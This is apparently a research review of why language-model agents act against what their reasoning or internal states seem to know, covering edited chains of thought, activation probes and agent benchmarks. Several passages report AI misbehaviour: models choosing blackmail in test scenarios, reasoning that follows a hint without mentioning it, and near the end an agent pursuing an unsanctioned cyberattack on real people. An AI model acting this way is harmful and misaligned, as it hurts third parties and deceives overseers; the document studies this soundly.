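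In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on a different memorised shortcut. They studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose scores on a mathematics benchmark had improved after training even though the rewards were faulty. They argue that the model had already memorised many of the answers and that the training made it more likely to retrieve them. They copied activations from the trained model into the original to find the layers responsible. Turning particular neurons up or down then increased or reduced the benefit from memorised answers. The equivalent test for Opus 4.6 would be to turn the "48" feature down and see whether the answer changes.

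### Other cases from Anthropic

The same system card has another example of two influences on one answer. A tool returned 492 as the solution to a mathematics problem, but the model misreported the result as 491, which was the correct solution. According to the attribution graph, attention to the tool's result favoured 492. The network had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and attention to that earlier result had the stronger effect, so the direct route supplied the correct number.

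In the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts and says it was around 70% less common than in Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered and gave the right response, but occasionally it gave up and returned something like an empty list.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. The model thrashed in other situations too, including on variable names in code, so incorrect answer keys aren't always the cause. Anthropic now thinks memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing. *Answer Thrashing*, a web page about the system card, describes the model trying to type "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but repeatedly producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". A competing output can therefore come from familiarity alone, even if training never mistakenly rewarded that particular answer.

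### From 48 to green

Gemma's greedy presses look similar because a correct calculation is followed by a different choice. But Opus 4.6 had been trained on the problem it got wrong, whereas Gemma can't have memorised the right button for a new bandit game, because the rewards are random. Gemma also didn't protest when it named green, gave a reason, and pressed it.

Thrashing is also much rarer, affecting roughly one training transcript in ten thousand, while 64% of Gemma's correct rationales preceded a greedy press. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since most training problems have no memorised wrong answer to conflict with the reasoning. The thrashing figure also leaves out cases where a model derives the correct answer and then writes the memorised one without visibly arguing with itself.

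To show that greedy choices arise in the same way, researchers would first have to find that Gemma's prompt action is also the greedy one on the steps where it scored the buttons correctly and then pressed green. They have some reason to expect this, since Gemma tried only about a quarter of the buttons when it didn't reason, and *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes greedy choices as the default for language models in bandit games.

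They would then need to find activity that favours green while the model is still reading the record of rewards, and trace its effect on the word "green" in the conclusion through a path that bypasses the written scores. Tracing only the press could miss the point at which the model made its choice.

Suppressing that activity while leaving the prompt and the scores unchanged should make Gemma name an untried button. Strengthening the activity on a step where Gemma would otherwise have explored should make Gemma choose green. Random changes of the same size should have neither effect. If they had either one, the result might only show that the intervention disrupts the model.

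The preference should also follow the rewards. If the researchers gave green's record to blue, the activity should favour blue. If it still favoured green, the cause would be something about the word or the colour. If suppressing the activity didn't change the choice, the fault would more likely be in how Gemma turns its scores into a decision.

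## Changing the reasoning and watching the action

The prompt shapes both the reasoning and the action, so the direct way to test whether the two are disconnected is to change the reasoning while keeping the prompt fixed. Such experiments show that written reasoning changes what some agents do, often by a lot. It is less clear whether the agents respond to the argument or only to the last action the text names.

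### Four ways to edit a rationale

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues applied four kinds of edits to the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model answering eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote about four sentences of reasoning per answer. Later studies have widely copied these edits.

- Truncation cuts the reasoning off and forces an answer from what remains.
- Adding a mistake puts an error into one sentence, and the model continues from there.
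- Paraphrasing rewords the opening sentences and leaves their meaning alone, to check whether the exact wording carries hidden information.
- Filler replaces the whole text with dots, to check whether the model merely benefits from having more tokens to compute with.

In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those people owned at least four. The experimenters changed 24% to 20% in a sentence of the model's reasoning. The model then calculated 6% and chose 4.67% from the options instead of the correct 7.2%, so the change had clearly affected its answer.

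These effects varied greatly between tasks. Cutting the reasoning short changed the answer about 44% of the time on algebra problems and 2% on easy science questions, averaged over the cut points. Adding mistakes changed it about 52% and 7% of the time, respectively. Paraphrasing the reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy, and replacing it with filler gave no improvement over having no reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's.

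An unchanged answer is hard to interpret, though. The large model got 96% of the easy science questions right without any reasoning, so the question alone was enough to produce the answer that the reasoning supported. Cutting text can't reveal the reasoning's influence when the model would give the same answer anyway. A changed answer can mislead too, because a page of dots might simply confuse the model. *CASE* (2026) still uses the filler test and counts the share of answers that change.

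The edited text therefore needs to support one particular different answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks where this is possible. In one, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking checklist items true or false and then gives a total. The experimenters flipped some of the items and asked for the total again. If the model relies on its checklist, the new total should match the edited checklist.

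Researchers tested twelve models on four tasks and compared two rates: how often a model's answer matched its own working, and how often it matched both that working and an edited version of it. On three of the tasks, the second rate was 18–23 percentage points lower on average. The biggest drop came when Qwen3-235B predicted the output of short programs. Its answers matched its own written steps 74% of the time but the edited steps only 17%. It could work out the output directly from the program, so it may have ignored the edited steps because they were wrong. On the chemistry task, which depends on adding up a checklist, the drop was only 6–13 points for the strongest models. Giving models a tool to carry out the final calculation removed most of the problem, so some of the failures came from difficulty drawing the conclusion rather than from ignoring the text.

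### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis separates the influence a prompt has through the reasoning from the influence it has by other routes. The version in *Making Reasoning Matter* starts with a problem X₀ and a variant X₁ that has a different answer. The model writes reasoning for each, Z₀ and Z₁. The experimenters then mix them. If Y₀₁ is the rate of correct answers to X₀ when the model sees problem X₀ with reasoning Z₁, and so on for the other combinations, then

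indirect effect = Y₀₀ − Y₀₁

direct effect = Y₀₀ − Y₁₀.

Experimenters measure the indirect effect by changing only the reasoning, and the direct effect by changing only the problem. In one example, X₀ asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and X₁ replaces Vulcan with Neptune. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenters ask about Vulcan but supply the reasoning about Neptune.

The same calculation works for two buttons. Suppose that in X₀ green has given high rewards and yellow is untried, while X₁ swaps their roles. Z₀ is an argument for trying yellow, and Z₁ is one for trying green. As in the earlier invented example, a good record puts a button 3 points ahead, and an argument adds 2 points to the button it supports, or nothing if the model is disconnected. The table gives the chance that each model presses yellow.

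| Record | Argument | Action-selection failure | Disconnected reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours green (X₀) | For yellow (Z₀) | 27% | 5% |
| Favours green (X₀) | For green (Z₁) | 1% | 5% |
| Favours yellow (X₁) | For yellow (Z₀) | 99% | 95% |

The indirect effect is 26 percentage points for the model with an action-selection failure and zero for the disconnected one. The direct effects are −72 and −90 points, negative because the record in X₀ makes each model less likely to press yellow, the button it should press.

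The example also shows why researchers should measure probabilities and not just the most likely action. In X₀, the model with an action-selection failure is still more likely to press green after either argument, so someone who recorded only its top choice would wrongly conclude that the argument had no effect. If green's record were worth 6 points instead of 3, the same argument would change the chance of pressing yellow by less than 2 percentage points.

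In *Making Reasoning Matter*, GPT-4 had an indirect effect of 40 points and a direct effect of 22 on yes-or-no questions that required several facts. On school mathematics problems, its indirect effect was 21 points, compared with 56 for the weaker ChatGPT. GPT-4 often identified the substituted working as wrong and continued with correct working. A model can therefore have a low indirect effect because it checks its reasoning, rather than because it ignores it.

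Mediation can also detect influences that the reasoning never mentions. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and selected the reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The longer the portion of this reasoning they pasted into a prompt without the hint, the more likely the model was to give the hinted answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also found indirect effects through reasoning that didn't mention the hint.

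### An agent in a maze

Most of these tests involve questions with a single answer. Okcu and colleagues applied several of them to an agent that has to act. They had gpt-oss-20b move one square at a time through the 9×9 key-and-door maze described earlier. At each step, the prompt showed the whole grid and whether the agent was carrying the key, but not its earlier moves. The model reasoned and then chose left, right, up or down. It made 3,194 decisions over 200 runs. The researchers also collected prompt actions for comparison.

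To judge whether each move made sense given what the model seemed to believe and want, the researchers estimated both. For beliefs, they trained activation probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together the probes gave a probability for each of the 142 possible states of the maze. For values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an agent's moves which outcomes it appears to prefer. It gives every state a value so that the agent's moves tend to lead to higher-valued states.

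Let Q(s, a) be the value of the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. E is an average over the decoded belief about s, and the maxima are taken over the four possible moves b. The belief-action gap for the chosen move a is

R = max E[Q(s, b)] − E[Q(s, a)],

which is the value lost by not taking the best single move under that belief. The value of perfect information is

I = E[max Q(s, b)] − max E[Q(s, b)],

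which is the extra value the agent could expect if it learned the exact state before moving. R and I add up to the expected regret, the average amount by which the chosen move falls short of the best move in each possible state.

Suppose the agent has two possible moves and could be on either of two squares, and the probes give a 90% chance that it is on square P and a 10% chance that it is on square Q.

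| Move | Value on P | Value on Q | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Right | 2 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Best move for each square | 5 | 4 | 4.9 |

If the agent goes right, R is 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4, because up was the better bet. I is 4.9 − 4.6 = 0.3, because knowing the square would help only a little. The expected regret is 2.7.

### Does reasoning close the gap?

Over all 3,194 decisions, the belief-action gap fell by more than 40% when the model reasoned first:

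| Average | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret (R + I) | 0.681 | 0.582 |

The decoded state became less precise over the same interval. On states not used in their training, the probes identified the agent's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. Their accuracy about the key fell from 100% to 89.5%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the agent's moves more consistent with its beliefs without giving it a more precise representation of the maze.

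But the vaguer picture may explain part of the fall in R. In the two-square example, suppose the probes become unsure and give each square a 50% chance. Up and right are then both worth 3 on average, so going right has an R of zero, and I rises from 0.3 to 1.5, even though the agent makes the same move as before. In the real results, R also fell and I rose. On the states kept out of probe training, total regret barely changed, from 0.700 to 0.670. The researchers always know the true state of the maze, so they could avoid this problem by calculating regret from that state instead of the decoded belief.

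The value estimates are also weak. On states kept out of the fitting, the fitted values correctly predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. A move that the estimated values don't explain counts as a gap, even if the error is in the estimate. The separate fits before and after reasoning also make the two columns harder to compare.

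After the agent reasons, the probes read only the last three tokens of the text, where the network may represent its chosen move more strongly than its location. The network can still attend to the grid in the prompt, so the drop in the probes' accuracy doesn't mean that the agent lost track of its position.

### When the move settles

In a subset of 1,276 decisions, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the agent's reasoning at up to 80 points and made the agent choose a move each time. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and the median commitment point was 49% of the way through the text. The probability of the move the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. This resembles the early commitment that Scalena and colleagues found in the same model on exam questions, but the maze agent's preference strengthened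 more gradually.

The agent usually settled on a move well before announcing it. In the 753 decisions with a clear announcement, the forced answer typically stopped changing 523 tokens before the announcement. The prompt gave the model an initial leaning, mostly towards going right. But when the agent eventually went up or down, that move had started with an average probability of only 0.14, so something after the prompt must have changed the preference.

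The model's preferred move rarely changed because it had corrected a fact about the agent's immediate surroundings. For 46 decisions, the researchers asked the model six questions after each sentence of its reasoning, covering the four neighbouring squares, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with an answer switching between right and wrong. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct. The model may still have made mistakes that these questions couldn't detect, such as planning a route around the wrong side of a wall three squares away.

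### Borrowed reasoning and inserted sentences

To test whether the reasoning text caused the preferences, the researchers paired the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move, then forced the model to move immediately. Over 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.60–0.67 to the move the borrowed reasoning had led to, and 0.13–0.17 to the move from the original prompt. The ranges cover borrowed text cut at about 10%, 50% and 90% of its length.

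This result rules out a complete disconnection between this agent's reasoning and its actions, but the prompt also affected its choices. With the text cut at the 90% mark, the model's top choice matched the reasoning in 98.5% of cases when the reasoning belonged to the prompt, and in 68.9% when it didn't.

It is less certain what the borrowed text changed. Before the commitment point, about two-thirds of the sentences in this agent's reasoning describe the maze. Reasoning borrowed from another decision may therefore describe a different position, and the model's move could be sensible for that position. In that case the text changed the apparent facts, and we can't tell how the model would respond to a new argument about the same facts. The first tenth of the borrowed reasoning was also enough to produce the effect, which is odd because in the agent's own runs the first tenth gave its eventual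 move a probability of only 0.35. The pairs may have come from unusually decisive reasoning.

A second experiment made a much smaller change. Okcu and colleagues stopped the reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence in which the model appeared to check the grid again and decide that its second-favourite move was correct. In 201 cases, this was not the move the agent had eventually made. The forced move switched to the suggested one at these rates:

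| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases, so the content mattered, not just the interruption. The insertion worked less well when the model was more confident. Part of that pattern reflects timing, because the model becomes more confident as the reasoning goes on, but a weaker link with confidence remained after the researchers controlled for timing.

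The inserted sentence named a move and called it correct without giving an argument, and the model had to choose a move immediately afterwards. The model might have copied the last move named, much as models in the poker experiment repeated the word on their decision line. In the diagram's terms, the experimenters inserted a stated conclusion (C) and found that the action (A) followed it. Gemma's failure in the bandit game seems to happen earlier, between the scores and the conclusion. To test that step, experimenters could insert only the argument, for example that a button has never been tried, and let the model write its own conclusion.

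*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) studied a robot controller that writes reasoning before it moves. When the instruction named the wrong object, inserting reasoning about the right one recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. When the instruction was correct, inserting reasoning about the wrong object reduced success by 20.8 points. Copying a single word is a less likely explanation for these results because the robot had to turn the text into physical movements. The controller could still have been following the object's name without using the rest of the reasoning.

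### Changing activations instead of text

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the move by directly editing the network's activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could predict how settled the model's choice was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern of the same size. Copying in all the activations from the last 12 reasoning tokens of another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

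The failure of the targeted edit doesn't show that such edits can't change the choice. The probe measured how settled the choice was, not which move the model preferred, so the researchers may have edited the wrong place. The model could also still use the prompt and all the reasoning before those 12 tokens. And the researchers had no edit known to work on this model, so they couldn't check whether the method itself was sound.

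In other models, similar edits do change decisions. Esakkiraja and colleagues used them to change whether models called a tool. An edit taken from an unrelated decision had no effect, which suggests that the pattern they used was specific to the choice. They applied it while the model read the prompt and throughout its reasoning, instead of only in a short window at the end. They left gpt-oss-20b out of these tests because its architecture, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, requires a different technique. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also describes edits at every token after the prompt, with random directions for comparison. The maze result therefore applies only to the activation edits the researchers tried on this model.

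### Walking into a reported wall

In the three cases mentioned earlier, the maze agent walked into a wall it could correctly report. Okcu and colleagues showed the model the same grid and varying amounts of its original reasoning, then asked about the wall.

As with the questions about rotten food in NetHack, a correct answer doesn't show that the model considered the fact when choosing its move. A question about one neighbouring square directs the model to that square, while the original task requires it to find a route through the whole grid. The researchers picked the three decisions because they were failures, so we can't use them to estimate how common such failures are.

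The agent may have noticed the wall and gone ahead because its preference for that direction was too strong, which would be an action-selection failure. It may just as well have overlooked the wall until someone asked. Adding a sentence to the original reasoning stating that the direction is blocked, without suggesting another move, could help distinguish these possibilities. If the agent then changed direction, it had probably overlooked the wall. If it still walked into the wall, an action-selection failure would be more likely.

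### How a model treats text it did not write

Text that is handwritten or borrowed from other reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write at that point, so the model may respond to it unusually. Macar and colleagues tested how much this matters in scenarios where models sometimes choose blackmail, by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. Handwritten and borrowed sentences hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated from the same point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

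By that comparison, experiments with handwritten text underestimate how much reasoning matters. Yet the handwritten sentence in the maze had a very large effect, possibly because the agent had to choose immediately. Macar and colleagues let the model continue reasoning, and it often ignored the inserted sentence or soon overrode it.

Models tend to recover when they can continue reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted errors, invented facts and irrelevant text into the reasoning of nine models, on problems that all nine had already solved. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check". The maze figures therefore measure how strongly a sentence affects the choice at that moment. Experimenters would have to let the agent finish reasoning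 to measure how often the sentence changes its final action.

Models' recovery doesn't seem to depend on realising that someone has edited the text. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, warned four reasoning models that their reasoning might have been altered. The models were generally only slightly better than chance at telling whether it had. They were much better at locating an irrelevant step once they knew one was there, so models may still treat text differently when it plainly doesn't belong.

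In the maze, telling the model to disregard the borrowed reasoning changed its forced move in only 5.8% of cases, so the text kept its influence despite the instruction.

### Why training can increase resistance

The maze agent usually followed borrowed reasoning, but Liu and colleagues found that agents resist substituted rationales more as training proceeds. Both findings can be true, because the influence of the text can shrink during training and still be large. The tasks also differ. The maze agent always has the same four moves, so it can at least attempt whatever move the borrowed reasoning leads to, while a rationale from a different household task may call for an action the agent can't attempt.

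Confidence probably explains some of the resistance too, as it did in the maze. Training made the agents' prompt actions more accurate in Liu and colleagues' study, and it probably made the agents more confident in them. Substituted reasoning would then have to overcome a larger lead, even if it changed the scores as much as before. In the button example, doubling green's lead from 3 points to 6 would make the model look far more resistant, although the argument for yellow would still be worth 2 points.

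Researchers could check this by inserting the same argument into the model's reasoning at several stages of training and comparing only decisions in which the model was equally confident beforehand. If the argument still changed fewer decisions in later versions, training would have weakened the influence of the reasoning text. If the difference disappeared, training would only have strengthened the prompt's direct influence on the action.

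## Knowledge measured apart from the written reasoning

A knowing-doing gap can appear in a model that writes no reasoning. Unfaithful text can't cause such a gap, but researchers then have to measure the model's knowledge another way. They can ask it factual questions separately or read its internal activations. Neither method shows directly whether the model used that knowledge when it chose an action.

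### Asking for the facts and the action separately

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* tests fourteen "System One" models, which take a situation and a list of possible answers and return a probability for each answer in a single pass, without writing a rationale. Developers use these models in agents because they are fast and cheap. For comparison, the paper also tests three ordinary language models with their thinking switched off and one reasoning model, GPT-6.1.

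Each of 19,663 test situations gave the model a goal, a history of actions and observations, and every action it could take next. Many came from simulated households, grid worlds and cooking games, and others from customer service and coding. The researchers asked the model for the next action and also asked factual questions about the same situation, such as what the agent was holding or whether its last action had succeeded. The model never saw its answer to one question while answering another.

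JEV, a commercial System One model, gave these results, as percentages of all situations:

| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Every factual answer right | 66.0 | 17.3 |
| At least one factual answer wrong | 10.4 | 6.4 |

73% of JEV's wrong actions came in situations where it had answered every factual question correctly. Across the six most accurate systems, which include GPT-6.1, this share ranged from 73% to 85%.

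These percentages understate the importance of misreading. JEV got all the facts right in 83% of situations, so if misreading had no effect on its choices, about 83% of its wrong actions would fall in those situations. The actual share is lower because JEV chose wrongly 38% of the time after getting a fact wrong and 21% of the time after getting them all right. The share tends to be higher for more accurate systems partly because they misread few situations, so few of their errors can follow a misreading.

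GPT-6.1's 85% also includes many actions that weren't mistakes, because the answer key listed only some of the best actions. The researchers used the simulators to measure how much worse each supposed error was than the best action. Of the GPT-6.1 actions marked as errors after correct reading, 34% in the household simulator and 96% in the cooking game were optimal.

Many of the other errors are probably real. Fourteen of the fast systems chose correctly more than half the time, and all fourteen failed on the same 141 situations despite getting every fact right. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect no such situations. A bad answer key could also make systems fail together, but GPT-6.1 chose an action listed in the key in 40% of the 141, so the key wasn't useless there.

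### When the facts are enough to decide

A model can answer every factual question correctly and still lack the fact that matters. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* offers a way to check for this without running any model. Take a group S of situations that share the same goal, the same rules and the same correct answers to the questions. Let G(s) be the set of right actions in situation s. The questions are sufficient for that group if

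⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅, taken over every s in S.

In words, at least one action must be right in every situation in the group.

Suppose an agent has to put a clean mug in the cupboard and is asked where it is, what it is holding and whether its last action succeeded.

| Correct answers | State of the mug | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen, holding the mug, last action succeeded | Clean | Go to the cupboard |
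| In the kitchen, holding the mug, last action succeeded | Dirty | Go to the sink |

No single action is right in both situations, so the questions don't meet the condition. A model that answers all three correctly and then puts a dirty mug in the cupboard may not have noticed the dirt. Adding a question about whether the mug is clean would fix the test.

Situations that share the same answers need to be compared all together, not just in pairs. Suppose there are three, and the right actions are "wash or wait" in the first, "wait or ask" in the second and "wash or ask" in the third. Every pair has a right action in common, but no action is right in all three.

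The six questions put to the maze agent also fail this condition, because two positions can have the same six answers but require different moves.

Even if the correct answers to a set of questions would be enough to choose well, the model may not have worked them out while it was choosing.

### What repaired the errors

The researchers built 1,200 situations that meet the condition. Each gave the model four ordered rules and a default action, with instructions to apply the first rule whose condition held. The history established eight facts. Four decided which rules applied, and each of the other four suggested a tempting action that the rules didn't call for.

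JEV answered the relevant factual questions almost perfectly. How often it chose the right action depended on how it received the facts:

| What JEV received | Right action |
|---|---|
| The history | 79.1% |
| The history and the four irrelevant facts, restated | 75.1% |
| The history and the four relevant facts, restated | 97.4% |
| The history and JEV's own earlier answers | 96.8% |
| All eight facts without the history | 100% |

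JEV could read the facts and apply the rules separately, but often failed when it had to do both at once. It made 251 errors when working from the history alone. In 125 of them, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one that also applied. In another 103, it acted on a fact that was true but irrelevant.

A short program also made the decision in place of the model, applying the rules in order to the model's factual answers. It chose the right action 99.6% of the time with JEV's answers, and between 96% and 100% of the time with answers from the other systems tested this way. The answers therefore contained enough information to decide. But because the program made the choice, its success can't show why the model chose badly.

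JEV's good choices when it saw its own answers are more informative. Those answers contained only facts from the history. JEV may not have put the relevant facts together until it had to answer questions about them. Or it may have already done so, and restating them gave them more weight against the irrelevant facts, which would fit an action-selection failure. How much each explanation contributes seems to differ between models. Removing the irrelevant facts raised JEV's accuracy by 8 points and that of Clef, another System One model, by 33.

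GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers, failed in a different way. It chose correctly 92.8% of the time, and it had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors. Its own answers barely helped because they repeated the same misreadings.

Gemma's greedy presses in the bandit experiment are harder to attribute to a failure to combine facts. JEV usually chose well once it was given its own answers, but Gemma had already written out the correct scores and still pressed a button other than the one they favored.

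### Facts and sub-goals in household tasks

The same repair did much less on the benchmark's ordinary tasks. In 644 household situations, JEV chose correctly 71.6% of the time. Giving it the facts a planner would need, including where it had seen each object and which places it hadn't searched, added 5.3 points, and a fuller description of the situation added 4.7. Telling JEV its next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or taking it to an appliance, added 16.3. The facts and the sub-goal together brought it to 92.9%.

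A sub-goal is already part of the decision, though. Telling an agent that it is time to put an object down rules out most of the available actions, so a large gain isn't surprising. JEV itself named the right sub-goal in only 66.8% of situations, and its own facts and sub-goals together added just 6.4 points.

The errors JEV made without help seem to have more than one cause. In 41% of them, it had every fact right but named the wrong sub-goal when asked, so it probably didn't know what to do next. In another 37%, it had every fact right and named the right sub-goal, but still took the wrong action. These are the best candidates for a real knowing-doing gap in this test.

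Extra facts can also lead to worse choices. In situations where the agent had seen one of the objects it needed but not another, Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 65.9% of the time on its own, but only 34.1% of the time after the researchers added the facts, which included a list of unsearched places. It tended to search when it should have fetched the object it had already found.

### Reading knowledge from activations

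*Interpretability without actionability* reports an apparently much larger gap. It tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient messages and notes, 144 of which described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. A program counted a hazard as caught if the response contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, the model caught 65 hazards, or 45.1%. An activation probe trained on physicians' labels had an AUROC of 98.2%.

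AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The 45.1% is the model's sensitivity, the share of hazards it catches, which depends on how readily it flags a case. A system that ranks every case perfectly can still have a sensitivity of 45% if it flags only the worst cases, while flagging every case gives a sensitivity of 100% without distinguishing hazards from harmless cases.

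The reported 53-point gap between knowledge and behaviour is the difference between these two figures, which measure different things, so it has no clear meaning. Like-for-like comparisons give smaller gaps. For a yes-or-no output, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The model's specificity, the share of harmless cases it correctly leaves alone, was 84.4%, so its output has an AUROC of about 65%, 33 points below the probe's. The probe's accuracy was 96% and the model's was 70%.

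As in the poker experiment, a crude parser created many of the contradictions, which accounts for much of the remaining gap. The parser missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", and a better version raised the model's measured sensitivity to 72.9%. The model had therefore caught about half of the 79 hazards it seemed to miss.

The probe's score may also partly reflect the style and vocabulary of the text rather than the model's assessment of the patient. A physician wrote the cases that contain 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from real patient encounters. A classifier that could only tell these two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe also scored 96% on activations from the network's first layer, before most of the computation had taken place.

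The most successful correction pushed the model's activations strongly towards their average for the hazards it had caught. The model then caught 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, but missed 4 of the 65 it had caught. A push one-tenth as strong fixed 5 misses and lost 5 catches, much like a push in a random direction. The researchers also tested Steerling-8B, a model whose design lets them turn named medical concepts up or down. Adjusting hazard-related concepts fixed 17 of 85 misses and lost 25 of 47 catches, while adjusting random concepts fixed 26 and lost 29.

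Even the best of these results is hard to interpret, because the counts cover only hazards. An intervention that made the model raise the alarm for every patient would fix all 79 misses and still catch every hazard the model had already caught, so the number of false alarms matters too. Some of the fixes may also be changes in wording that the program happened to recognise. And if the probe detects something that the model doesn't use, the model never had much knowledge for the interventions to bring out.

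### Knowing when to use a tool

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested whether agents know when they need an outside tool, such as a weather service, and whether they then use it. They asked the model to list the tools a task required without doing the task, and separately let it work freely and recorded the tools it used. They then took the share of tasks where only the list was right and subtracted the share where only the tool use was right. A positive result means that the model was right more often when listing tools than when using them.

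Thinking seemed to remove this surplus in Qwen3-235B on 310 tasks that could be solved only with tools:

| Version of Qwen3-235B | Only knowing right | Only acting right | Surplus of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.9% | 1.3% | 42.6 points |
| Thinking | 4.3% | 2.4% | 2.0 points |

Li and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model turn a correct judgement about tools into the matching action. Their results on 398 other tasks, which required no tools, suggest a simpler explanation. The standard version correctly listed no tools for only 8% of these tasks. Because it listed tools almost every time, its near-perfect score on tasks that did need them is weak evidence that it could tell when tools were needed.

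The thinking version also used tools more freely. It correctly avoided them on about 19% of the tasks that needed no tools, compared with 45% for the standard version. A model that uses tools more often will do better on tasks that need them, even if its actions follow its judgement no more closely. This could explain much of the fall from 42.6 to 2.0.

Thinking doesn't reliably close the gap in other models either. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a surplus of 44.5 points on the tasks that needed tools. In 42% of the tasks that required no tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking switched on, correctly judged that it needed none but used one anyway. On tasks that mixed the two kinds, GPT-5 identified the right tools but used the wrong set 74% of the time.

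### Separating misreading from misacting in a supply chain

In the STOCKTAKE benchmark, Deb and Krishnan read the agent's knowledge from the reasons it writes each week, so their test can't rule out unfaithful text. What it adds is a way to put a price on bad decisions. The importer's six hidden conditions change from week to week whatever the agent does. A second language model reads the agent's reasons and records which conditions they describe as a current problem. Deb and Krishnan score the agent's actions separately, by comparing its costs with those of two automatic policies facing the same events:

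skill = (C_base − C_agent) / (C_base − C_oracle).

C_base is the cost of the simple ordering rule. C_oracle is the average cost of the statistical policy, which updates the probability of each hidden condition every week, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the cheapest of a short list of actions. In one scenario, the simple rule cost $9,101, the statistical policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, Sonnet saved $562 and the statistical policy saved $2,169, so Sonnet's skill was 562/2,169, or 0.26.

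Many benchmarks compare an agent with a policy that can see hidden information, so the agent may fall short only because it knows less. Deb and Krishnan avoid this by giving the statistical policy the same weekly reports as the agent. They argue that any shortfall must then come from how the agent acts on its beliefs.

That claim is too strong, because two agents can form different beliefs from the same reports. The statistical policy also knows the true odds of each problem starting and ending, while the agent gets only a verbal description. An agent that correctly names port congestion may still misjudge how long it will last, which affects the best order. Naming the problem therefore does not meet the sufficiency condition, and some of the lost skill may come from misreading that the test can't detect.

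The transcripts show this difficulty. In the scenario above, Sonnet 5 recognised the congestion and had no stock left, but ordered nothing. It wrote that 104 units were already on their way, although the congestion it had diagnosed was delaying them. The importer ended with four consecutive weeks without stock. Sonnet's action matched its written reasons, so the error was in those reasons.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake during a two-week canal closure. It diagnosed the problem correctly, then flew in stock and ordered another 80 units, although 117 units were already in transit and weekly demand was about 20. The costs continued after the canal reopened. A count of shortages would miss this failure, but the skill score includes its cost.

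### Knowledge available and knowledge used

The difference between having and using knowledge matters most when an agent does something harmful. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned cyberattack during a test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in the test took sustained action against real people and organisations. Such tests give models open internet access and run with some safety filters disabled. If a model answers, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful, its answer doesn't explain why it would attack anyway. It might not consider the harm until asked, or it might consider the harm and go ahead.

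A correct answer to a separate question shows that the model could get the information from what it was given, which rules out the simplest explanation for a bad action. But asking also points the model to the fact, as with the maze agent's walls. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, for example, listing the factual questions before the decision, without any answers, raised the accuracy of most systems by 1 to 3 points.

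Answers to separate questions can also understate a model's knowledge. GPT-6.1 chose the right action in 95% of the household situations but named the answer key's sub-goal in only 35%, so its choices evidently didn't depend on naming the sub-goal that way. The six most accurate systems took the right action in 62–70% of the situations where they got at least one fact wrong. The fact may not have mattered in those cases, or the model may have used it without being able to report it.

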